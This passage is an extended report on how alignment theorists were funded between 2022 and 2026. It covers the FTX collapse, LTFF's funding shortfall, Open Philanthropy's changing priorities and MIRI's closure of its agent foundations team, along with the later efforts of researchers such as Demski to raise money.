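The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a charity working on alignment theory, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set aside the full amount. It called the decision particularly straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money and might struggle to raise more. In 2024 ARC returned the grant to the FTX estate, less its legal and administrative costs.

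Other institutions could also absorb the loss. Effective Ventures agreed to return everything it had received from FTX in 2022, about $22.5 million, without drawing on its projects' budgets or new donations. The University of Toronto was preparing to return a research grant of almost $500,000, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*.

Individuals had to rely on their savings. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher, received two grants totalling $33,000 in the summer of 2022 for a project to find or train other research analysts. She stopped work when she heard the first rumours about FTX, and by then she had spent four-fifths of the money. Her grants fell outside the 90-day period but inside the two-year one. She received only one email claiming to come from the estate, and she ignored it because it looked like a scam. After the deadline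 she decided that the unspent money was not hers. She tried for months to return it, got no reply, and planned to give it to Feeding America, a hunger charity.

Van Nostrand did not think this showed unusual virtue. She often moved between clients and kept ample savings, so dropping a project at short notice was normal for her. She thought other people should give up money they had neither spent nor earned, unless doing so would ruin them. She counted taxes and similar commitments as already spent.

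Van Nostrand also knew someone who had quit a job and moved to another country on the assumption that FTX's money would always be there. When the fund collapsed, this person had to pay to move home and start again. Van Nostrand thought the decision would have been foolish even without the fraud, but she did not think that accepting a grant in good faith should leave someone with a bill. She did not give the person's name or field, so nobody can check the story or tell whether the person worked on alignment theory. Most of the evidence about individuals is similarly hard to check. Some of those with the most to lose also had good reason to keep quiet, since people in the field warned one another that the estate's lawyers would read whatever they wrote online.

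### The theorists among the grantees

Only a few of the fund's known grantees can be linked to alignment theory. The clearest case is Levine at Cornell, who received $1.5 million through the open call, partly for his students and collaborators. His grant and ARC's total $2.75 million, more than the fund's 119 small grants combined. The largest known sums for theory therefore went to a university professor and an established charity, and neither depended on the fund for a salary the way an independent researcher would have.

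It is much harder to tell how many independent theorists the fund supported. None of the grants that Beckstead and colleagues described in June was explicitly for agent foundations, embedded agency or natural abstraction. Kwa's was for "research on AI safety", which could cover almost any work in the field, and Peng's included money for computing, which suggests experiments. Van Nostrand recalled that regrantors had supported many independent AI safety researchers, but she did not say what they worked on. A student who spoke to Howcroft guessed from the numbers in online groups that hundreds of university students held grants of $10,000 to $50,000, but that estimate covers every subject the fund supported.

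The fund's website went offline after the collapse, but the Internet Archive kept copies of its grant lists. One person who added up the grants got $132,745,920, almost exactly the June total. By September, however, the website had put the total at $160 million, according to The Logic. If both figures are right, the lists leave out about $27 million of later grants and investments. They cover only the grants the fund chose to make public, usually with a sentence or two about each. The fund had also not necessarily paid every grant it listed, as Kettnaker found with an award he had every reason to think was settled.

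Wentworth also had a one-year grant from LTFF, which was only two months old when the FTX Future Fund collapsed, so he did not have to look for a new grant that winter. Someone whose LTFF grant ended in November, or who had turned to a regrantor instead, would have been much worse off.

The collapse also affected theorists who had never taken money from FTX. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, had accepted a Future Fund grant despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. In the comments on the resignation letter by Beckstead and colleagues, one of Lightcone's staff explained that he had hoped FTX's money would come with more freedom, and that taking it would leave Open Philanthropy and the other funders with more to give to everyone else. After November 2022, organisations and individuals who had relied on FTX had to ask those same funders for support.

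## Open Philanthropy's changed priorities and the shortage of small grants

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped giving LTFF a fixed sum and instead offered to add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million. A sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, got the same offer. Bergal, who worked at both organisations, planned to step down as LTFF's chair by the end of October. Much of LTFF's money had come from Open Philanthropy, so the decision affected many people who had never applied to Open Philanthropy directly.

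### Why the two funders separated

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund had made both organisations keener on a grantmaker visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. EA Funds hoped that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy in public. It also wanted to support work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising. Each organisation would also be less exposed to the other's mistakes.

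Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, wrote that she wanted LTFF to rely less on Open Philanthropy's opinion of it, but also to have time to find other supporters. Open Philanthropy's match gave more weight to outside donors who had looked at the fund and liked it, and Zabel warned readers not to treat the match as a strong endorsement from her. Open Philanthropy would not match the largest donors, because Zabel did not want LTFF to replace one dominant funder with another.

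In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, gave donors another reason to welcome the change. Under the old arrangement, Open Philanthropy could respond to an extra $1,000 from the public by giving LTFF $1,000 less and spending the money on its own projects. The donor would in effect have paid for something Open Philanthropy chose. With a match, Open Philanthropy gives more when the public gives more.

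The match also shrank when the public gave less, so below the cap, each $1 fall in donations reduced LTFF's income by $3. EA Funds expected donors to give about $120,000 a month, or $360,000 with the match. If they had given a third less, LTFF would have received only $240,000. Donations had already been falling for a year, and EA Funds thought this was partly because cryptocurrencies and technology shares had done badly. The fall in Meta's share price had also reduced Open Philanthropy's capital. Although LTFF was becoming more independent in its decisions, its income still depended on some of the same markets.

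### How much money LTFF needed

LTFF thought it could spend $1 million a month on projects that met its standard. Expected funding of $360,000 a month left a shortfall of $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months. Without a special appeal, donors would probably give only about $720,000 in that time.

At the end of August, Zhang and Parikh published an appeal with a lower target of $2.7 million, although the fund's needs had not shrunk. The earlier target of $3.84 million had included matching money from Open Philanthropy, while the new one covered only donors' contributions. They reached the new target by adding $200,000 for running costs, which brought the total to $6.2 million, and subtracting the $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy would contribute at most. Under the earlier calculation, donors would have given about $2 million altogether, but matching that in full would have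 taken $4 million, more than the cap. The new target therefore asked donors for about $700,000 more.

By 13 September LTFF had about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, worth $3.3 million with the match. Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024*, an account of the fund's grants, that donors eventually used up the whole match. That took at least $1.75 million in donations and gave LTFF at least $5.25 million in total. Unless people kept giving after the match ran out, LTFF was still $950,000 short of its target.

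### What the shortage did to applicants

In 2021 Wentworth encouraged people to enter the field because it had money. In July 2023 he wrote, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, that the situation had reversed within the past month or two. Grantmakers used to tell him they lacked people worth funding, and now they lacked money. He was mostly repeating what he had heard, but LTFF's accounts support him. The fund had spent about $1 million a month that spring and had $992,871 in reserve on 3 July, enough for roughly another month.

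LTFF had little in reserve, partly by policy. It evened out its spending over a few months but did not usually save in good years for bad ones. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that its managers did not claim to know when money would be most useful, and that donors had complained about funds that held cash instead of spending it. Large foundations could also invest spare money better. The policy was reasonable for a fund that expected donors to respond to its needs, but it meant that a fall in donations affected applicants within months.

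The first effect was that Bergal and colleagues put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed LTFF's standard. Those applicants had to wait to find out whether the fund could pay for their work.

LTFF also raised its standard for funding. On its scale from −5 to +5, an application needed an average score of about 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August. To show donors what this meant, Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of applications by score, worked out which ones different budgets would fund, and picked some at random from each band. They blended these into fictional examples.

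LTFF would have funded one of the examples even if it had raised only $100,000. This was a $55,000 stipend for a strongly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science to spend a year investigating new ways in which the most advanced AI models fail. The only example explicitly about agent foundations was an $85,000 grant for a computer scientist with a doctorate who wanted a year to move into that field. This person had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety but had produced little with it. LTFF would have funded the move only if it had raised about $7.5 million for six months, more than it had ever spent in six months.

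A single blended example is weak evidence of how LTFF rated agent foundations in general, and the disappointing first grant would have counted against this applicant in any subject. But the application would have met the standard of early 2022, and by August 2023 it was far below the standard, as were many beginners' applications. Zhang described a common sort of applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university whose mentor liked a project that the fund's managers did not. He thought a typical applicant of this sort would have just passed before November 2022 and just failed afterwards.

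Applicants also waited longer because the fund was short of money. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Linch (2023) and other managers explained that they were holding some applications until more donations came in and trying to interest other funders in them, which took time. Linch was also putting fundraising ahead of replying to people. Borderline decisions had become harder too, because choosing one good project now meant turning down another.

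Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame for the delays. She thought part-time managers were badly placed to handle so many applications, and that the collapse of FTX had made this worse by bringing in more applications and raising the stakes of each decision. She changed the application form to warn people that LTFF might miss their deadlines and to suggest they also apply elsewhere.

One participant in the question session was harsher, pointing out that LTFF still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks. He understood that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after that deadline to find out what was happening. Zhang thought the criticism was fair, but Parikh disagreed because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview, another funder. Someone with long experience of charity fundraising guessed that two months was faster than 80% of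 institutional funders. A researcher with six weeks' savings cannot wait that long, though an established charity can usually plan around the delay.

The fund's reports allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after the shortage began.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
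| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |

LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%) from May 2023 through March 2024. People sometimes misquote this as its acceptance rate for calendar year 2023.

LTFF seems to have coped by making fewer grants. The average grant did not shrink, but that average includes grants to organisations, so stipends for people working alone could still have become shorter. Habryka had considered cutting stipends to help the fund withstand shocks, even if some talented people left as a result. He was unsure because growing public concern about AI might bring in new money, or might bring in more researchers and lower pay anyway.

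The managers protected alignment to some extent. They decided, with no objections from anyone on the fund, to spend nearly all of their limited money on it at the expense of subjects such as pandemics. But theorists were competing with a growing number of other alignment researchers. Many graduates of SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had applied for grants to continue the research they began there. Habryka thought their applications were unusually good, and the applicants needed answers quickly.

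The standard for funding peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by spring 2024. People working alone could still be close to the line between acceptance and rejection. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a fictionalised list of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly accepted or rejected in the second half of 2024, begins with a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent research on AI safety.

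### Why Open Philanthropy did not take them on

Habryka had told donors that the next $1.3 million of grants would be among the best he had seen as a grantmaker. At the September session, someone asked why Open Philanthropy did not pay for them if they were that good.

One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers estimated that only around 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had no open application for direct work on AI safety at the time, though it funded some individuals and groups it found in other ways. Only one person there worked full time on technical safety grants. The grantmaker warned against concluding that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it. LTFF could forward good applications that it could not afford to fund, but Open Philanthropy did not want to promise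 to evaluate them.

Small grants were a bad fit for a funder with so few staff. According to a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, with a median of $239,000, while LTFF made 135, with a median of $19,000. The commenter suspected that large and small grants took similar administrative work, so a well-known organisation might get $1 million more easily than an unknown individual could get $10,000. Another commenter replied that what mattered was whether the grantmakers knew the person or organisation applying. A theorist known only to a few other theorists would be at a disadvantage on either account.

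Open Philanthropy had also raised its standard. In *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023), published when it ended the pause that followed the collapse of FTX, Holden Karnofsky described how it had chosen the new standard. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants they had made over the previous 18 months to reduce catastrophic risks and support the people working on them, along with some made by FTX's funders. Karnofsky merged these rankings and divided the result into tiers. He also estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital for this work was to last 20 to 50 years.

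Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, which accounted for about 40% of the money in its recent grants. It would fund the fifth tier only under certain conditions, including that a grant not take too long to investigate. Adding the fifth tier brought the share to about 70%, and Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable estimate of the share of past giving that would still qualify. He stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants. The time condition probably worked against theory as difficult as Kosoy's, since a $100,000 grant can rarely justify weeks of a grantmaker's attention.

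Even with the higher standard, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's total giving in this area to stay level or rise, because so many more good projects now lacked funding. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* reports that its annual giving across all causes nearly doubled in about two years, to more than $750 million. It also began to expand the technical team, whose head announced three vacancies in Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team*, posted in autumn 2023, in addition to one already advertised. People who lived on small grants were short of money in a year when the field's main funder was growing. Most of its money went out in large grants, and few of its staff could assess someone working alone.

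### The narrowing of 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, withdrew from several areas of work and decided not to enter new ones for the time being. It estimated that these areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one field it supported. It said it had expanded too fast for its leaders to give every area proper attention, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work.

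Moskovitz explained this further in the comments on Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*. He wrote that each area took some of his energy, even when it took little of his money, and that he found that energy harder to spare for causes he was not fully convinced by. He would rather leave those causes to donors who felt strongly about them. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, added that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. He also called the field's heavy dependence on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks.

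The 2024 decision may not have cut alignment theory directly. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* noted later that year that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had not published a list of the areas they had dropped. One commenter who tried to compile a list named wild animals, invertebrates, digital minds and gene editing. Good Ventures said it was not leaving any entire programme, so technical AI safety as a whole was not at risk. When Good Ventures reopened some areas in October 2025, it named digital minds, right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller fields such as research on the long-term future, but not agent foundations.

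The argument that followed was more about where else theorists could get money. Habryka had helped build SFF and later Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to let other wealthy donors give alongside Tallinn. He said Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on either. According to him, it had also kept his organisation, Lightcone, waiting six months on its last funding request, then said it would support only LessWrong. He stopped most of his work on Lightspeed, largely for that reason.

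Another commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy's money would have made funding more diverse. To the commenter, it seemed natural for Tallinn to pay for the grantmaking system because he already wanted to give, and a fund that Open Philanthropy paid for would still depend on Open Philanthropy. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, and that other donors would have supplied the grants. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged Habryka, because he too wanted more funders. He had seen FTX's arrival as the start of that, but after FTX failed he was no longer confident that others would follow.

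Habryka's account of what Open Philanthropy's staff told him gives one side of private conversations. But both men agreed that the field had become too dependent on one funder, and a second large donor might have especially helped theorists whose work Open Philanthropy's few specialists did not favour.

### How much theory the 2025 call covered

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy finally opened a large public call for technical work, its *Request for Proposals* (2025). The funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, and said it could spend much more if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and a project could include salaries for six months to two years. For anyone who qualified, these terms were better than those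 of a typical LTFF grant.

Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and warned that three others would have to meet a high standard. It advised people with a choice of topics to avoid those three. Four of the 21 areas were closest to theory:

- **Estimating rare misbehaviour**, a favourite, meant using knowledge of a model's internal workings to calculate how often it would do something too rare to find by random testing.
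- **Inductive biases**, which had no special mark, covered theoretical work on why trained models generalise well or badly and how likely they are to scheme against their developers.
- **Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI** had to meet the high standard. It meant research to help people think more clearly about future dangers and how to avoid them.
- **New approaches to aligning superintelligence** also had to meet the high standard. Proposals had to offer an entirely new research agenda and explain how it would deal with scheming.

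Agent foundations did not appear by name, but much of it would probably have fallen under the last two headings, where applicants faced the high standard. Someone working on natural abstraction might have done better under inductive biases, since Wentworth's hypothesis is partly about what learning systems end up representing. Open Philanthropy also expected to fund some work outside the list, but gave it lower priority. Theory was therefore eligible, but the theory Open Philanthropy actively sought was mostly about trained neural networks. There seems to be no public breakdown of how much of the $40 million went to theory of any kind.

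Open Philanthropy gave several general reasons for its choices but did not explain each marking. It thought AI systems able to do most knowledge work might arrive within a few years, and that experiments on current models could already show how such systems might go wrong and which safeguards would hold. It described reasoning about the risks of far more powerful systems as extremely difficult. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant as an objective ranking of importance.

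Open Philanthropy still accepted much of the theorists' argument. It doubted that any existing safety technique would keep working once AI became far more capable than people, and thought that solving this would take fundamental research and a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It pointed out that engineers trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of well-tested theories, not just trial and error. Soares and Fallenstein had used chess to make a similar case in 2014. But they started from the idea of an agent and hoped to reach conclusions that would apply to any future machine, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly wanted theory that started from the neural networks people were already building. That preference makes sense if superintelligent systems turn out to resemble today's models, but is riskier otherwise.

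A reader of *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a post about the call, welcomed many of the topics but was disappointed to find so little on alignment itself, meaning how to build a system that does what its developer intended. The only area he considered directly relevant was the search for better ways to train models out of bad behaviour. He did not expect much from the new approaches to superintelligence either, so he was not asking for more abstract theory. An earlier, harsher critic had complained that Open Philanthropy was relying on AI to help with alignment, and that the methods for keeping that AI aligned would not work on superintelligence.

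In the comments on his 2023 post, Wentworth responded to a suggestion that governments might put $100 billion a year into alignment. He argued that the average researcher in a field decides which ideas spread, because most readers and referees are average researchers. If money attracted many people who did not understand the central problem, he thought, they would come to set the standards and eventually control the grants. Medicine can recover from this to some extent, because clinical trials show which treatments work. Alignment has no equivalent test, so he expected useless work to survive longer.

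One commenter replied to Wentworth that alignment funders already judged people mostly by superficial signs, and that universities, despite their faults, gave many bright people the time and freedom to follow their own judgement. Another replied that Wentworth's argument might hold for theory, but much less for experimental work, where researchers find out fairly quickly whether an idea works. This commenter added that machine learning had grown enormous, largely on public money as far as they knew, and still made progress. The difference between theory and experiment helps to explain Open Philanthropy's choices in 2025. It was inviting applications even from people who had barely thought about the topics, and a newcomer's experiment is easier to judge than a newcomer's definition of agency.

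### Coefficient Giving

By early 2025, Good Ventures was approaching the yearly spending its founders had planned, and Open Philanthropy was turning to advising other donors, as it explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year. A wider range of donors could eventually help theorists, if any of them take an interest in alignment theory. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published figures for its spending on theory in 2025 or 2026.

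Open Philanthropy still has trouble finding experienced grantmakers, and it encourages those it has to look for gaps in the field themselves. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes how a grantmaker might choose a neglected problem, write a plan for a new organisation, and then look for founders. This might help a theorist if a grantmaker already believes the theorist's problem is important. Someone like Wentworth, who was working on a question few others had thought to ask, would still need a funder willing to consider a proposal it had not planned for.

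## MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team in 2024

MIRI's agent foundations researchers lost their jobs at the end of June 2024 because MIRI's leaders no longer expected the work to produce results in time. MIRI still had plenty of money. It expected to finish that year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and had not run a fundraiser since 2019, partly because of the large gifts it received in 2020 and 2021.

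### From research to policy

MIRI had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. From 2017 it put most of its effort into a newer programme that involved more engineering, and it kept new research private by default.

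In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue their main efforts there. He was not assessing agent foundations. MIRI kept supporting both programmes on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while its leaders looked for a better plan. They found none they believed in, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim".

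In early 2024, Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in late 2023, explained why MIRI had changed its strategy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, so there seemed to be less time left. MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

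MIRI therefore decided to work mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought this very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to find ways to enhance human minds first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Anyone who holds that view has less reason to employ theorists now, even if there is plenty of time.

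At least one staff member disagreed in print. This person accepted a short campaign for regulation but thought MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run was research. They suggested that MIRI use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could use. Bourgon wrote at the time that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team.

### The decision and the alternatives

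About five months later, in its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results soon enough. MIRI praised the team's work, and a MIRI employee later called it a "slam dunk" for its time and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

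MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team by changing its focus or by making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Under the sponsorship, MIRI would have received and administered donations restricted to the team's work. The theorists would have kept a legal home, and MIRI would not have had to pay them out of its own reserves.

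MIRI did not explain why it rejected these options, except to say that parting ways "made the most sense". Rob Bensinger, who worked there, came closest to giving a reason when readers asked. He wrote that MIRI's leaders as a group did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it good that the research existed. That explains why MIRI stopped paying salaries, but it explains less well why MIRI refused to hold other people's money for the team. MIRI may have wanted to avoid the paperwork and legal responsibility of sponsorship, or been too busy hiring for its new communications and policy teams, but Bensinger did not mention either reason.

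Several people inside and outside MIRI advised Abram Demski, a member of the team, to continue roughly the same work rather than change focus. Like MIRI, Demski thought progress was slow. He later told potential donors that this was the biggest problem with his line of research, and that such abstract work often takes decades to find a use. He continued because he thought the questions were important and neglected, and that AI might soon make the research much faster.

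### The argument over the closure

Readers argued about the decision in the comments on the newsletter. One reader understood why an organisation that mainly campaigned for a pause might want to restructure the team, but not why it would decline even to sponsor the team. The reader wrote that the benefit of a pause is that people can do something with the extra time, and asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were "going to eat".

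Another commenter wanted MIRI to maximise the length of any delay to dangerous AI multiplied by the rate at which researchers gained insight into alignment. By this measure, a delay during which nobody learns anything useful is worth nothing. The commenter made an exception for a nearly complete and indefinite halt, but saw no clear way to get one.

Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that agent foundations would add much to *r*, so the formula alone does not show whether MIRI should have kept the team. If they were right, MIRI lost little by closing the team, and any money it moved to a campaign that increased *T* was well spent. The formula also leaves out other uses of a delay, such as enhancing human intelligence, which they had come to rely on. Bensinger replied that MIRI remained open to alignment research, whether it would be valuable without a pause or only with one. Someone asked him what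 either kind of research might look like.

The best case for the separation came from a commenter who had at first thought it a serious mistake. The commenter had written, but never published, an open letter against the closure, arguing that the theory might prove critical and should be ready for a time when AI could help with the research. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money, control their budget and choose their problems, than at MIRI, where they worked for people who had no hope in their work. Another reader added that leaving MIRI might make it easier for theorists to get money from funders who disliked its politics.

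One can accept both arguments, since the theory could be worth doing even if MIRI was a bad place to do it. The commenter had spent a few weeks trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship and thought it would probably work for most of the individuals. The problem was timing, because the salaries were about to stop and the team had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. A second commenter thought pushing for a common agenda was a mistake and preferred an umbrella organisation where each person could follow their own ideas. The first commenter agreed that this was the most likely short-term solution.

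### How Demski paid for his research

Demski had worked on the team full time since 2017. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, published on 8 August 2024, he wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. In the first half of the year, while he still had a salary, much of his research time had gone into the discussions that led to the closure, and later into applying for grants and looking for jobs.

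He set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly sum. He did not expect it to be his main income, but he liked the idea of being supported by people who valued his work, without regularly having to justify it to grantmakers. His highest suggested pledge was $50 a month, and a reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of such pledges to earn a salary. He added a $500 option, and someone soon took it.

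That autumn Demski agreed to mentor people through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He noted in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that nobody was paying him for this and that he was still looking for money. He also drafted an appeal, Manifund's *Understanding Trust*, for a website where donors can pay for individual projects. His budget for 2025 was as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
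|---|---|---|
| Salary | 60% of the $100 an hour he could earn elsewhere, full time | $124,800 |
| Health insurance | $800 a month each for himself and one dependent | $19,200 |
| Total | | $144,000 |

He asked for a smaller share of his market pay than the 70% LTFF used as a rule of thumb, although he added the insurance separately. The total was less than 3% of the $5.6 million MIRI expected to spend in 2024.

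Demski had applied to both SFF and LTFF in midsummer. SFF gave him $10,000 as a speculation grant, a payment it can make before its evaluators have finished, and then decided not to fund the application. LTFF had not given him a definite answer when he wrote the appeal, which he intended to post in December. He had waited about five months, although the fund had been promising answers within eight weeks the year before. Patreon brought in around $2,000 a month, or one-sixth of his budget.

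Demski did not post the appeal in December, because he had found a private donor by other means. The donor had no grantmaking procedure for him to satisfy, but also no existing way to pay him. The two spent about six months, and some money on lawyers, working out how to transfer the gift given taxes and other complications. They eventually used Manifund after all, and Demski set the target of his appeal at the $100,000 he expected from the donor. He thought he could live on about that much with some compromises.

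By January 2026 Demski's funding position was much better. He reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) that grants and donations had paid for his research for 2025 and 2026, and that his total runway was longer than that. He had begun raising money for 2027. He did not name all his funders, so it is unclear whether LTFF eventually contributed.

Few people were better placed to make this search than Demski. He had co-written *Embedded Agency*, had a doctorate in computer science and 12 peer-reviewed papers, and ranked 17th on LessWrong by votes on his writing. A less established theorist with the same savings might well have taken another job before a donor appeared.

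### Garrabrant, Eisenstat and the others

Much less information is available about Garrabrant. He does not appear under his own name in either list that SFF published in the two years after the closure, and he does not seem to have discussed his income publicly since then. He may have had savings, a private donor or a grant in another name.

Sam Eisenstat, another theorist associated with MIRI, found support sooner. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $103,000 for his research, all of it from Jaan Tallinn. According to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), an extra $5 million in the round would have brought Eisenstat another $70,000, and an extra $10 million would have brought him $130,000.

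The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a much larger sum for him the following year. It also lists James Payor, a theorist whose results Demski hoped to build on, and the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), a new organisation.

| Recipient | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's research | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| James Payor's research | Not listed | $202,000 |
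| AFFINE, technical research | Not listed | $165,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | Not listed | $79,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |

Payor had already received $210,000 as a speculation grant, so under SFF's rules he kept the larger amount. MIRI would receive most of its award for 2025 only if it raised an equal amount from other donors, and by then it was spending mainly on communications and policy.

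MIRI had not withdrawn from theory completely. In both rounds, SFF named MIRI and the fiscal sponsor Ashgro as the charities to receive Eisenstat's money, and in 2025 each was due to get half. This looks similar to the arrangement MIRI's leaders had declined to make for the whole team, but SFF did not describe the terms, and Eisenstat's relationship with MIRI may have differed from his colleagues'. MIRI was still supporting a small amount of its own alignment research at the end of 2025.

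Bourgon and Soares, who closed the team, also had some say in the theorists' later funding. They were two of the six evaluators on the main track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, one of three panels that advised Tallinn on which grants to make. The main track recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's funding and $43,000 of AFFINE's. The fund published only a total for each panel, so it is impossible to tell whether either man spoke for or against the theorists.

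### An attempt at a shared home

AFFINE resembles the umbrella organisation that the commenters discussed in June 2024, but it is not simply the old team renamed. It describes its purpose on Manifund as keeping "alignment's pre-paradigmatic frontier alive", meaning giving slow attention to the field's most confusing questions. AFFINE thinks funders and employers discourage this work because they want visible results.

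SFF made two grants to AFFINE totaling $244,000, including $20,000 it had already advanced, and both went to Ashgro on AFFINE's behalf. SFF does not publish what applicants ask for, so outsiders cannot tell how much of AFFINE's request it met. The freedom track panel recommended $161,000, about two-thirds of the total. The main track panel recommended nothing for algorithm design.

At Demski's budget of $144,000 a year, the two grants together would support one researcher for about 20 months, which is too little to replace a whole team's salaries. SFF did not list Demski or Garrabrant as a beneficiary. AFFINE also received a $10,000 donation through Manifund to prepare an event.

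In 2026 AFFINE held its first seminar, a residential month for thirty participants, most of them with some scientific or mathematical training. Demski and Vanessa Kosoy were among about twenty mentors, and Demski gave a talk by video. According to *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), the organisers thought there were too few good mentors for everyone to have one, so they built an app where participants could offer to teach each other particular topics. At first participants did not believe that their output would go unjudged, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers solved this by saying plainly that the goal was ambitious theory, not anything on which participants could make significant headway in a month.

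A month after the seminar, participants gave an average rating of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. The organisers put little weight on such figures, and a month is too short to show whether anyone will go on to do useful theory. In the retrospective, Demski said that Claude 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, had passed a tipping point for him and let him keep making progress in a new way. That is one person's impression, but it fits the argument in the unpublished open letter of 2024 that theorists should still be at work when AI became able to help them.

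AFFINE's organisers planned a second seminar, as early as the end of 2026, and a fellowship for people who wanted to think for longer. The first seminar gave theorists colleagues for a month, but an institutional home would also have to provide a salary and administrative support for several years. AFFINE has not announced that it can offer this to the researchers who left MIRI.

### Twelve thousand dollars a semester

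Some theorists needed much less than a salary. Steve Petersen, a philosopher who has developed a theory of abstraction, wanted $12,000 a semester to buy himself out of teaching a course. A friend and collaborator, who admitted to possible bias, appealed for the money on LessWrong. The friend considered Petersen an important link between academic philosophy and AI safety, and noted that abstraction was central to the work of both Wentworth and Eisenstat.

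Two semesters would have cost $24,000, the same as Demski's income from Patreon for a year. Petersen needed so little because he already had a university post and wanted to free up only some of his time. The friend thought it was not much money "in the grand scheme", but a lot to ask of most individuals.

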